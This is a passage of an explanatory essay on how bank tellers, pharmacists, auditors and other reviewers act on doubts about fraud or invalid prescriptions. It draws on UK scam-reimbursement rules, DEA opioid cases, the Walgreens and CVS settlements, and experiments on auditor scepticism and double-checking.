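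In 2025 the scheme produced 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and UK Finance credits it with saving customers £58.8 million. That is about £4,900 a call and one arrest for every 88 calls. The figures do not show how many callers were wrong about the customer, or how many victims left the branch with their money because staff did not call. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reported that the scheme saved £54.7 million that year and that efforts to extend it beyond branches seemed to have stalled.

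Since October 2024, British law has allowed a payment firm up to four business days to make an outgoing payment, instead of the usual one, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

### Customers who want to go ahead

A hold interferes with an adult's use of her own money. Pamela Teaster, one of the BankSafe evaluators, told KFF Health News that American financial firms used to give this more weight, believing that adults were capable of making poor choices and should be left to make them.

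There are good reasons for that attitude. A teller knows very little about a customer's life, and most people who want cash for their grandchildren are not being scammed. Customers are also entitled to give money to relatives whom a bank manager thinks undeserving. Most of the state laws single out customers above a certain age, usually 60 or 65, so a capable retired accountant can face delays that a careless 40-year-old would not. The New Zealand ombudsman scheme took the view that age alone does not make a customer vulnerable.

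The objection is weaker when the customer has been deceived. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill wrote that we may hold back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Ms. W wanted to get her grandson out of jail, and paying a fraudster did nothing to achieve that. If the bank had held her wire for a day while somebody rang the grandson, it would have been helping her do what she intended.

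Mill also thought that when the danger is uncertain, we should warn the traveller and then let him decide. Ms. W's bank did roughly that. But Mill's traveller understands the warning, whereas fraudsters often tell the customers they coach that bank staff will lie to them or are under investigation. Dominique thought she was helping the police catch dishonest bank employees, so a warning from an employee might have confirmed the story. A warning gives such a customer a real choice only if it comes from somebody she still trusts, and finding that person can take longer than a conversation at the counter.

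The objection is stronger when the customer still wants to pay after a check. The Atlanta Fed's *When the Financially Exploited Elder Doesn't Want Your Help* (2023) describes a 76-year-old man who sent more than $3.6 million to an unknown person in 42 international transfers over six months. His bank suspected exploitation and arranged meetings, which he did not attend. It stopped one wire, and he moved the money to an account at a credit union. The credit union was suspicious too and reported the case to adult protective services, the local agency that investigates such abuse. The man turned out to be mentally competent, so neither institution could do anything more. The 42 transfers were discovered shortly after his death.

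The employees in this case all suspected a scam and tried several ways of stopping him. A longer hold might have given him time to reconsider, or he might have gone to a third institution. He was found competent, but that did not settle whether he was choosing freely, because a competent person can believe a lie. To respect his decision, the bank needed to know whether he understood who was receiving the money, which an assessment of his mental capacity could not establish.

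Holds also burden the people they protect. For *Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination*, Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2026) conducted 12 interviews with victims of financial exploitation, or their representatives, about temporary account holds. Most understood that the hold was meant to protect them, but some felt it infringed their financial autonomy. Many were confused about its purpose or how long it would last, and some had trouble paying their bills. The researchers recommend that victims keep access to some of their money during a hold. Stopping only the suspicious payment would avoid much of the hardship, unless the fraudster already had access to the account.

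All of these victims had lost money, $52,690 on average, so the suspicion behind the hold was correct. The study did not include customers whose payments were legitimate, who would presumably be less forgiving. At the end of 2025, Marguerite DeLiema was still studying how well holds work, and DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) wrote in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that there was very little research on how to protect older people from fraud. Lawmakers choosing between a 15-day and a 60-day hold will know little about how much the extra weeks harm customers until somebody also asks those whom banks wrongly delayed.

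## Pharmacists who doubt a prescription

American pharmacists sometimes have a legal duty to refuse a prescription even though a doctor has approved the drug, whereas many bank workers aren't sure they may refuse a customer. The duty applies to controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioid painkillers that the government restricts because people abuse or resell them. A prescription for one is valid only if a practitioner wrote it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is mainly responsible for this, but under the federal rule in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the rule and can revoke a pharmacy's registration to dispense these drugs.

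A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can easily dismiss the doubt because a doctor signed it. Deferring to the doctor is usually sensible, since the doctor has examined the patient and the pharmacist hasn't. But it is a mistake if the patient forged the prescription, or if the doctor runs a "pill mill", a practice that prescribes drugs to people with no medical need for them.

### From a red flag to a decision

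Pharmacists and regulators call the signs of an invalid prescription red flags. DEA's *Pine Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2026) describes several at a pharmacy in Ocala, Florida. One doctor had prescribed 90 tablets of oxycodone, an opioid, to each of six people. Several patients were getting oxycodone with a muscle relaxant, a combination that people often abuse. One patient traveled about 634 miles from home to the doctor, then to the pharmacy and back. The pharmacy did not ask for a hearing, so the DEA treated its own allegations as admitted and revoked the pharmacy's registration. Nobody at the pharmacy explained what the staff had thought about these prescriptions.

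In the DEA's view, a suspicious pharmacist must question the prescription and refuse to fill it if she can't resolve the red flag. She can start by checking the state's prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of the controlled drugs each patient has received, including from other pharmacies. Federal law doesn't require her to check it, though according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits DEA Use of Red Flags in Pharmacist Liability*, doing so is an expected part of the job. She can also question the patient and phone the prescriber.

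Calling the doctor works well against a forgery, because he will say he never wrote the prescription, but it is nearly useless against a pill mill, because the doctor will confirm that he did. A pharmacist can detect a pill mill only by seeing what the doctor prescribes to many patients, and the DEA acknowledges that the pattern may take a long time to recognise.

The appeals court opinion in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Willett, 2026) describes how Laura Neumann, who owned a pharmacy in Tallulah, Louisiana, dealt with red flags. Three of her patients were taking risky combinations of drugs. Neumann testified that she had checked the diagnosis codes for one of them and talked to the patient, who took an opioid for shoulder pain and a sedative for anxiety. For the other two, she said she had been satisfied by the explanation from the prescriber, who was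 her father.

One of those two patients also paid cash for her controlled drugs, which can be a way to avoid an insurer's checks. Neumann said the patient had lost her job and her insurance. But the records showed that she paid for her other drugs differently, and the DEA inferred that she was still insured.

Neumann had written notes about this patient's earlier prescriptions but not the disputed ones, and the judge at the agency's hearing gave her testimony little weight. Without notes, it is hard to distinguish a pharmacist who resolved a doubt from one who ignored it or never had it. The DEA therefore expects pharmacists to document how they resolved each red flag. In support, a Federal Register notice cites two rulings by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida. Brushwood objects in *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"* that the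 agency has never put the phrase "red flags" into a regulation.

### When an ignored suspicion counts as knowledge

The federal rule punishes a pharmacist for "knowingly" filling an invalid prescription, which on its own would give pharmacists a reason not to ask questions. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes that reason by treating people as if they knew a fact that they deliberately avoided learning. Under the two-part test the Fifth Circuit applied in Neumann's case, a pharmacist is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that the prescription is invalid and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

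The DEA had long used a broader standard, under which a pharmacist was liable if she knew or had "reason to know" that a prescription was invalid. In February 2026 the court rejected this standard and set aside the order revoking Neumann's registration. It also held that the DEA must prove the prescriptions were invalid when the doctor wrote them, which the agency had not tried to do.

For a prescription that really was invalid, the two standards would probably work out as follows.

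| What the pharmacist did | "Reason to know" | Fifth Circuit's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an obvious red flag | Liable | Not liable |
| Noticed it and sincerely accepted a poor explanation | Liable | Not liable |
| Thought the prescription was very probably invalid and avoided checking | Liable | Liable |
| Thought there was a one-in-five chance that it was invalid and filled it | Liable | Not liable |

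In the last row, the pharmacist overrides her suspicion but would not be punished under the Fifth Circuit's standard. A one-in-five chance easily justifies a phone call, but it is not a high probability. Even a pharmacist with a stronger suspicion might escape liability by saying she was too busy to call the doctor, since being busy is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

The broader standard makes a pharmacist liable for what somebody else later thinks she should have noticed, so her safest course is to refuse whenever a red flag appears. The court also warned that the DEA's reading of a related rule would "convert every act of negligence under state law into a federal felony" (quoted in Hull and Palmer, 2026, *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA's Longstanding Interpretation*).

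The ruling binds courts only in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, according to *Case Law* (Williams and Burns, 2026). Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, accepted the DEA's broader standard in 2008. Researchers could use this disagreement to measure how legal risk affects refusals. They could compare the change in opioid refusal rates at independent Texas pharmacies after the ruling with the change in a state it doesn't cover. Large chains would be less informative because they may apply one policy nationwide.

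### How pharmacists judge the patient

The sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello interviewed pharmacists about these decisions for her book *Policing Patients* (2024). *Pharmacists' Opioid Decisions*, an extract in Filter, describes them sorting patients into those who deserve opioids, because they are in physical pain, and those who don't. Law enforcement pressed pharmacists to be careful, while employers pressed them to be quick. They could lose their licence or face arrest for supplying the wrong person, and could harm a patient and get into trouble with their employer for refusing the wrong one.

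Before the databases, pharmacists had little information, and getting more was slow and risked angering the doctor, the patient and the pharmacy's manager. They therefore relied on how patients looked and behaved. They were suspicious of people who looked unkempt, had needle marks, paid cash, asked for tablets of a particular colour or shape, or were too friendly. A 63-year-old pharmacist near Wichita, Kansas, told Chiarello that "the flags just start waving" when a talkative stranger came in.

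Some of these cues are better than others. A person who plans to sell the tablets has a reason to care about their shape, though a patient who once reacted badly to another brand might care too. An unkempt appearance is much weaker evidence, because illness, pain and poverty can all cause it. Experience won't necessarily teach a pharmacist which cues to trust, because if she turns away a talkative stranger, she will rarely learn whether he was in pain.

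The databases helped pharmacists decide faster and with more confidence. They probably also made refusing easier, because a pharmacist can point to a record. But the record lists what a patient has received without giving the reason. Neumann's patient with the shoulder pain was switching between two specialists, which in a database could look like collecting opioids from several doctors.

Chiarello argues that the databases, disguised as health-care technology, brought law-enforcement habits into pharmacies, and that policing patients has become routine. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* raises a similar worry about NarxCare, commercial software that analyses database records to help clinicians judge a patient's risk. A pharmacist who disagrees with such software has to defend her judgement, much as she does when she doubts a doctor.

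Chiarello's interviews explain how pharmacists think, but they can't show how often pharmacists fill prescriptions they doubt. An online experiment in *Pharmacists' Rating of Relevance of Available Information* (Torres, 2010) came a little closer to measuring this. Each pharmacist read about a prescription for an opioid, an antibiotic or a muscle relaxant that people sometimes abuse, and rated how relevant various facts were to deciding whether the prescription was valid. Torres had sorted the facts in advance into ones that should settle the question, ones that should raise suspicion and ones that should not matter.

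Pharmacists rated all three kinds of fact as more relevant for the opioid than for the antibiotic, including the facts that should not have mattered. They apparently gave every fact more weight because the drug was riskier, which would make them suspect more good prescriptions as well as more bad ones.

Only 104 of the 2,328 pharmacists Torres tried to contact gave usable answers, or 4.5%. The thesis gives the response rate as 7.7%, presumably because Torres excluded some of the 2,328. Pharmacists with strong views about opioids may have been more likely to reply. Torres also asked the pharmacists what was relevant, but not how suspicious they were or whether they would dispense the drug. A better experiment would have each pharmacist estimate the chance that a prescription is invalid and then choose whether to fill it, call the doctor or refuse. Giving half of them a long queue of other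 prescriptions would show whether time pressure changes the estimate or only the choice.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Software also warns doctors and pharmacists about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations, and they can usually dismiss the warning and carry on. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

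Many of those overrides are correct. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts shown to clinicians prescribing drugs to outpatients. The clinicians overrode just over half, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of alert. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts about equally often, 77% and 78% of the time, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tracked only how often its staff overrode alerts would miss this difference.

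A clinician who overrides an alert may not have found the prescription suspicious. After dismissing dozens of useless alerts in a day, she may click past the next one without reading it. These clinicians were also prescribing drugs, not checking someone else's prescriptions, so the figures for pharmacists could be different.

### The cases against Walgreens and CVS

The US government has accused the largest pharmacy chains of making it impractical for pharmacists to act on their doubts. According to the Justice Department's *Nationwide Lawsuit Filed in Rhode Island Alleging CVS Knowingly Dispensed Controlled Substances*, CVS had filled unlawful prescriptions since October 2013, including some for dangerous quantities of opioids and some from doctors it knew were running pill mills. The department blamed low staffing, performance targets and pay incentives. It also alleged that CVS ignored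 evidence from its pharmacists and kept them from warning one another about certain doctors.

The case began when Hillary Estright, a former CVS pharmacist, filed a lawsuit in 2019. The government alleged that CVS "knew that its pharmacists lacked the time" to meet their corresponding responsibility, according to Legal Dive. Pharmacists called the work "soul crushing" because they could not both meet the company's expectations and do the job safely, according to the complaint quoted in The Lund Report.

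A rough calculation shows how staffing could have this effect. Suppose a pharmacist handles 300 prescriptions in a 12-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If 30 are for controlled drugs and a proper check of each takes 10 minutes, those checks take five hours, leaving about a minute and a half for each of the other 270. Unless she has help, she will fall behind if she checks properly, and a company that pays her for speed will penalise her for the delay.

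In one case, CVS staff reported their doubts about a Texas pain doctor, Howard Diamond, escalating his prescriptions for internal review 13 times between 2014 and 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit* (2024). He had written prescriptions for one patient who was already dead. The government alleged that CVS let its pharmacists keep filling his prescriptions even after prosecutors had charged him. Diamond later pleaded guilty.

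If that is right, thirteen escalations that led to no block may have weakened later suspicions. A pharmacist who knows that head office has reviewed a doctor and taken no action can reasonably assume it found nothing wrong. And if pharmacists can't warn one another, a patient turned away at one store can go to the next, like the Chase customer.

The government made similar allegations against Walgreens. The Justice Department alleged in *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million* that the company filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between 2012 and 2023 and pressed pharmacists to work too quickly to check them. Walgreens also allegedly refused to share its internal data about prescribers with its pharmacists. Pharmacists would need such data to recognise a pill mill, because phoning the doctor won't expose one.

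Walgreens settled in April 2025 for $300 million, plus $50 million if the company is sold before its 2032 financial year. The settlement included no finding of liability. Walgreens said it could now close all its opioid litigation with governments, on terms that favoured its cash flow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025). For seven years, it must require pharmacists to confirm that controlled-drug prescriptions are valid, provide enough staff for this, and block doctors it knows are writing illegitimate ones.

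CVS fought its case for longer. It asked the court to dismiss most of the claims, arguing that the government had not shown that doctors wrote the about 9,500 disputed prescriptions unlawfully (Gavin, 2025). The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument in Neumann's case ten months later, though its ruling did not bind the court in Rhode Island. CVS had also complained that pharmacists faced "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards".

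In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million and add safeguards, but admitted no wrongdoing and said it strongly disagreed with the claims, according to Newsday's *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). Walmart had settled similar allegations for $50 million that August, according to the DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

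All three companies settled, so no court decided in these cases whether staffing and targets caused pharmacists to fill bad prescriptions. The allegations are plausible, and several came from people who had worked in the pharmacies, but the companies' records could provide better evidence. They would strongly support the government's account if they showed that stores with fewer pharmacists per prescription filled more of the prescriptions that the company later blocked, and that this changed when staffing changed.

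### Patients turned away

Some patients have the opposite complaint, that pharmacists avoid filling their prescriptions. In *The Fake Excuses Pharmacists Use to Avoid Filling Opioid Prescriptions*, Crystal Lindell, a writer who takes morphine for pain, says a pharmacist told her that her insurer would not pay for two refills in one calendar month. Lindell called the insurer, which had no such rule and had received no claim. When she went back, the pharmacist said it must have been a mistake and filled the prescription.

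Someone close to Lindell called his pharmacy on a Saturday, when he couldn't reach his doctor, and staff said they had never received his prescription. He persuaded them to look again on Sunday, and they found it. The label on the bottle was dated Saturday. Another common answer is that the drug is out of stock, which patients can't check.

Lindell believes that pharmacists invent many of these obstacles to discourage patients. Some may be honest mistakes or real shortages, and her account can't show how common they are. But a pharmacist who is afraid to refuse openly would have a reason to give a false excuse, because saying "we're out of stock" avoids accusing anyone.

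The excuse is worse for an honest patient than an open refusal. If the pharmacist said what worried her, the patient could show her a diagnosis or ask the doctor to ring. A patient who is told that the tablets are out of stock doesn't know there is a concern to address. Excuses also keep wrong refusals out of the records, because the pharmacy can log a shortage or an insurance problem instead. Someone who wants tablets to sell can try the next pharmacy, but a patient recovering from surgery may give up. Lindell's mother, who was in no state to argue after a hip replacement, accepted fewer tablets than her doctor had prescribed.

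Rules that replace judgement can also exclude honest patients. Accurate Clinic's *Letter to pharmacist regarding 50 mile policies* (2026), from a pain doctor in Louisiana, describes how a CVS near the clinic turned away a patient because she lived more than 50 miles from the pharmacy. Many of the doctor's patients have no insurance and so can't use a mail-order pharmacy to avoid the rule. The doctor has an interest in getting prescriptions filled, but also says patients travel far because very few pain specialists in the area accept uninsured patients.

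The distances at the Florida pharmacy suggest that a 50-mile rule would not even stop most of the prescriptions that worried the DEA. The agency counted 67 that it thought involved abnormally long journeys, but only 28 of them went to patients who lived more than 50 miles from the pharmacy. The rule would have let the other 39 through. One of those patients lived just 10 miles away, and the DEA objected to the roundabout trip by way of the doctor.

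An uninsured patient of a pain specialist is likely to raise several red flags. She pays cash, she travels a long way, and her doctor prescribes similar drugs to many people. A pharmacist who treats these as separate evidence will become much too suspicious. Suppose that 2% of opioid prescriptions are invalid, and that paying cash and travelling far are each three times as common with invalid prescriptions as with valid ones. If the two were independent, seeing both would raise the chance that the prescription is invalid to about 16%. But if honest patients travel far mainly because they have no insurance, the distance adds little once the pharmacist knows that the patient is paying cash, and the chance stays close to 6%.

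A wrong refusal can also do more harm here than at a bank. A patient who takes opioids every day may face withdrawal as well as pain if she misses a refill. If a wrong refusal does half as much harm as a wrong approval, the refusal threshold is 33%, well above either figure. Both figures would still justify a phone call.

A busy pharmacist may not have time to call the prescriber, and both filling and refusing are quicker. She will tend to fill the prescription unchecked if she worries most about her employer's targets, and to refuse it if she is more afraid of the DEA. Tougher enforcement can therefore replace wrong approvals with wrong refusals without making anybody better at telling good prescriptions from bad ones. Lindell says this has happened, and that many chains are in effect rationing opioids because of the settlements.

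The Walgreens settlement addresses part of this problem. With enough staff, pharmacists could check a doubtful prescription instead of guessing, so they should fill fewer invalid prescriptions and refuse fewer valid ones. Blocking a doctor spares each pharmacist a separate confrontation, but it also cuts off any of that doctor's patients who are really in pain, and they may struggle to find another doctor. The Justice Department's summary of the terms mentions no duty to help those patients or to count the valid prescriptions that pharmacists refuse. Walgreens could therefore satisfy the government by refusing more prescriptions, including valid ones.

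A pharmacy chain could follow up a random sample of refused prescriptions by contacting the doctor and checking the patient's diagnosis. The sample would need to include refusals that staff recorded as out of stock. The doctor's word isn't enough if he runs a pill mill, so the reviewers would also need to look at his other prescriptions.

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription on a Saturday and can't reach the doctor until Monday also needs an option between filling all of it and filling none. Where the law allows, she could supply enough tablets for the weekend and tell the patient what she still has to check. Someone with a forged prescription would then get only a few tablets instead of 90, while a patient with a genuine one would still have enough medicine until Monday.

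## Who pays for a wrong refusal and who pays for a wrong approval

A pharmacist who refuses a valid prescription hears about it at once from the patient. If she fills an invalid one, the harm happens elsewhere, and probably nobody will connect it with her. Bank tellers are in a similar position. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance (2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites a claims firm's evidence that people may take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. By then the teller who sent the first payment may have changed jobs. Only about half of victims ask for their money back.

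Suppose a wrong approval would feel 50 times as bad to a reviewer as a wrong refusal if she always heard about it. Her private refusal threshold would be about 2%, the same as her organisation's in the earlier example. If she hears about only one wrong approval in ten, a wrong approval feels on average five times as bad as a wrong refusal, and her threshold rises to 17%. This can happen even if she isn't selfish, because she may be learning from the consequences she sees.

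Holding a request to check it can prevent both errors, but it takes time, and somebody has to justify that time if the check finds nothing. The best experiments on this problem come from auditing.

### Auditors who investigate and find nothing

Auditors check a company's accounts before approving them, so management is in effect the requester. An auditor who sees figures that don't fit together rarely refuses outright and instead does more testing, which works like a hold. The extra hours can push the audit over budget and annoy the client, and there is usually an innocent explanation. In one experiment, 26% of the auditors had never found a material misstatement (an error or fraud large enough to matter).

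Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors treat auditors who investigate by asking 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to rate a fictional junior called Sam. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the experiment with 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms. In their version, Sam noticed that a sporting goods division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated, went well over budget, and found that the division had moved some work overseas.

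Half the seniors then read that the accounts were correct, and the other half read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early. In both versions, Sam had seen the same warning sign and decided to investigate.

On a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant "met expectations", Sam scored 3.26 after finding a misstatement and 1.65 after finding none, a gap of about one standard deviation. In the original experiment, the scores were 3.18 and 1.69 when Sam had kept the senior informed. The researchers call this tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the result, the outcome effect.

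None of the remedies tested worked. In the original experiment, neither consulting the senior beforehand nor having a supportive audit committee made much difference. In the replication, half the seniors saw a note in the budget file that explained the inconsistency and cited the auditing standards that called for more testing. After finding nothing, Sam scored 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it. The note may have made seniors slightly more willing to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit, but it didn't improve Sam's rating.

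Sam still scored above expectations after finding nothing, so the penalty is relative. It could still matter, because audit firms rank staff against one another and small differences can affect promotion. A more serious limitation is that no senior rated a Sam who ignored the inconsistency and finished on time, which is the comparison a junior auditor needs when deciding whether to investigate. If ignoring it would have earned a 2, Sam would need to find a misstatement in about 22% of investigations to average the same rating by investigating.

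Seniors may reasonably value a misstatement that Sam finds, since the purpose of the audit is to find errors. But Sam controls only the decision to look. A firm could ask supervisors to rate that decision before anyone knows the result, and not to change the rating afterward. In the experiments, the seniors already knew the result when they read the explanation, which may be why the explanation didn't help.

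### Why a reward can backfire

Firms could also reward auditors for justified investigations that find nothing, but Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2022), in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, found that this can make auditors less sceptical on their next task. According to NC State (2021), the researchers' explanation is that auditors see the reward as better than expected and then avoid risks that might spoil it.

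An earlier version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes an experiment with 112 audit seniors. Each read that they had already investigated a doubt about a client, found nothing, gone over budget and caused friction. Their manager then rated half of them "exceeded expectations" and half "met expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward. Next they examined the client's sales, which had supposedly grown by 9% while measures such as customer numbers had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

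Among the unrewarded auditors, 35% wanted more testing when the fall was 1%, and 70% did when it was 41%. The size of the fall made little difference to the rewarded auditors, only 44% of whom wanted more testing when it was 41%. Both groups recognised that the larger fall was harder to reconcile with the sales figures, but the rewarded auditors were less inclined to act on it.

Rewarded auditors were also less inclined to escalate the trend. The share of unrewarded auditors who planned to mention it to their manager rose from 31% for the smallest fall to 79% for the largest. Among rewarded auditors, the share rose only from 44% to 53%.

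This is unusually direct evidence of people failing to act on a doubt, because the researchers measured recognition and action separately. But each of the six groups had only about 18 people, so the difference between 70% and 44% could be due to chance. Across all three sizes of fall, the reward made no clear difference to how many auditors wanted more testing. The published paper's three experiments make the finding more credible than this one alone would.

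In the published paper, auditors also became more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded investigations that were justified but found nothing. Staff may see a single good rating as luck, but they can judge from a supervisor's record what to expect next time. If the same is true in banks, praising a teller once for a hold that proved unnecessary won't achieve much unless she believes the next one will also count in her favour.

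Supervisors' incentives may matter too. In a survey in the earlier version, 127 auditors rated a subordinate who had investigated and found nothing. Those who expected their own superiors to reward them for the subordinate's scepticism gave higher ratings. So did those who were used to consulting their supervisors, a result that NC State also reports from later published work. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing a firm's culture would change its ratings.

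Software that produces more false alarms could make it harder for supervisors to reward scepticism consistently. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) say that false alarms and consistent rewards have opposing effects on auditors' scepticism. If the software flags ten times as many accounts, a supervisor who rewards every justified investigation will have to pay for many more that find nothing.

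### Adding a second signature

Organisations often require two people to approve a risky request. Suppose a reviewer working alone would stop 60% of bad requests. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop 84%. But each may rely on the other to look carefully. If this lowers both catch rates to 40%, the pair will stop 64%, hardly more than one reviewer working alone. If both rates fall below about 37%, the pair will stop fewer bad requests than one reviewer would.

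Sharing the blame can lower the catch rate. If a reviewer working alone feels that a wrong approval is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, she may feel it is only two and a half times as bad when a colleague has also signed. Her private threshold for refusing then rises from 17% to 29%. This is diffusion of responsibility, Darley and Latané's explanation for the results of their seizure experiment.

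The second reviewer also has a sensible reason to relax. If the first reviewer has already stopped 60% of the frauds, the requests that reach the second are less than half as likely to be fraudulent as before. But the second reviewer can't rely on this if the first approved a doubtful request because she knew somebody else would check it.

In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 got a fully independent check. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Where the hospital required a double check, doing one was not clearly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

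When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). They may have put more effort into a check they had asked for, perhaps because something worried them. Or the nurses who asked for extra checks may have been more careful anyway. Nearly all the required checks took place in some form, so the study is better evidence of how nurses carry them out than of what would happen without them.

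*Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) comes closer to measuring effort. In the experiment, 42 people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, and half of them worked after a robot that had already marked most of the defects. On the five boards where the robot had missed one, the people working after it found 3.3 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups inspected nearly the whole of each board and said they had tried hard, so people can apparently carry out every step of a check and still pay less attention.

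A second signature is therefore most likely to help if the second reviewer examines the request before learning what the first decided. The first decision then can't influence her, but each reviewer may still rely on the other to catch problems. The organisation could test for this by planting requests that should be refused and comparing how often each reviewer catches them when she signs alone and when she knows a colleague will sign too.

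### Moving the loss to the bank

If reviewers approve bad requests because somebody else bears the loss, one remedy is to make their organisation bear it. British courts have been reluctant to do this for payments that customers authorise. The UK Supreme Court case *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) concerned Fiona Philipp, whom fraudsters had persuaded to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should not have followed her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to think she was being defrauded.

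The court disagreed. A bank must be careful when someone acting for a customer, such as a company director, appears to be stealing from that customer, but it has no such duty when the customer clearly authorises the payment herself. The court let Mrs Philipp pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money. It left regulators, the government and Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse victims.

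Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such scams who paid by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules would still not help Mrs Philipp, because they exclude international payments.

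Many large banks had been reimbursing victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members returned 68% of what their customers lost. Other firms returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The table applies these averages to a £10,000 scam. It assumes that a wrong refusal costs the bank £200 and that the victim now gets a full refund.

| Bank | Bank's loss before | Bank's refusal threshold before | Bank's loss now | Bank's refusal threshold now |
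|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending bank in the voluntary code | £6,800 | 2.9% | £5,000 | 3.8% |
| Sending bank outside the code | £1,700 | 10.5% | £5,000 | 3.8% |
| Receiving bank | Usually nothing | None | £5,000 | 3.8% |

The rules give banks outside the code a much stronger reason to stop a payment, and they give receiving banks a new reason to do so. A sending bank that already reimbursed most victims now has slightly less reason to stop a payment, because another bank pays half of the reimbursement.

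### What happened after October 2024

Victims have got more money back. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rules, firms returned £316 million over the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Frontier Economics gives a lower figure of 65%, up from 54%, because it includes many scams that the rules don't cover.

It is less clear how much fraud the rules prevented. Frontier Economics found that scams cost about 21% less in the rules' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance, which represents the banks, replied that such fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its figure includes frauds from before the rules began. Frontier Economics counts scams by when they happened, which is the better way to judge a new rule, but it included only those that victims reported within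 six months, so its estimate is weak evidence about slow scams such as investment fraud.

Some fraudsters may also have switched to payments the rules don't cover. Losses from international payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that rise, the net fall in fraud would be £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. The true net fall is probably between £34 million and £73 million, unless slow scams also fell or fraud would otherwise have grown.

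The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics relies partly on fraud having fallen most at the firms that had the most before. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by between 52% and 94%, and the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with the incentives having worked, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period would tend to be closer to the average in the next even without a new rule.

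Firms' actions are more persuasive. Of the 12 firms outside the voluntary code, 6 had introduced or changed payment delays since April 2023, compared with 2 of the 11 that had followed it or reimbursed at similar rates. One firm outside the code expected its losses to rise to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began holding suspicious payments while staff investigated. The firm called the risk of such losses "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses came to about half the forecast.

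There is little sign that expecting a refund has made customers careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution, but that figure partly reflects how willing firms are to use the exception, since one rejected more than a quarter of its claims for this reason and others rejected none. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew about the rules, which is a better reason to doubt that customers changed their behaviour.

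### Does the teller behave differently?

A bank that loses £5,000 to a scam doesn't take it from the teller's pay, so the new rules change her decisions only if the bank changes her job. It might give her a specialist team to ring, clear permission to hold a payment, or a manager who stops complaining about the queue. If she still faces the same targets and angry customers, she may be no more willing to refuse a suspicious payment than she was before.

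Most of the changes that firms reported didn't depend on counter staff. Twenty of 23 firms had improved their software for spotting suspicious outgoing payments, and about 12 had started questioning customers more often. According to Frontier Economics, some firms created specialist teams to talk to customers in the riskiest cases. A bank can prevent a lot of fraud this way without making any teller more willing to refuse a payment. The evaluators interviewed firms, trade bodies and consumer groups, but their evidence on prevention describes what firms did, so we can't tell from it how individual tellers responded.

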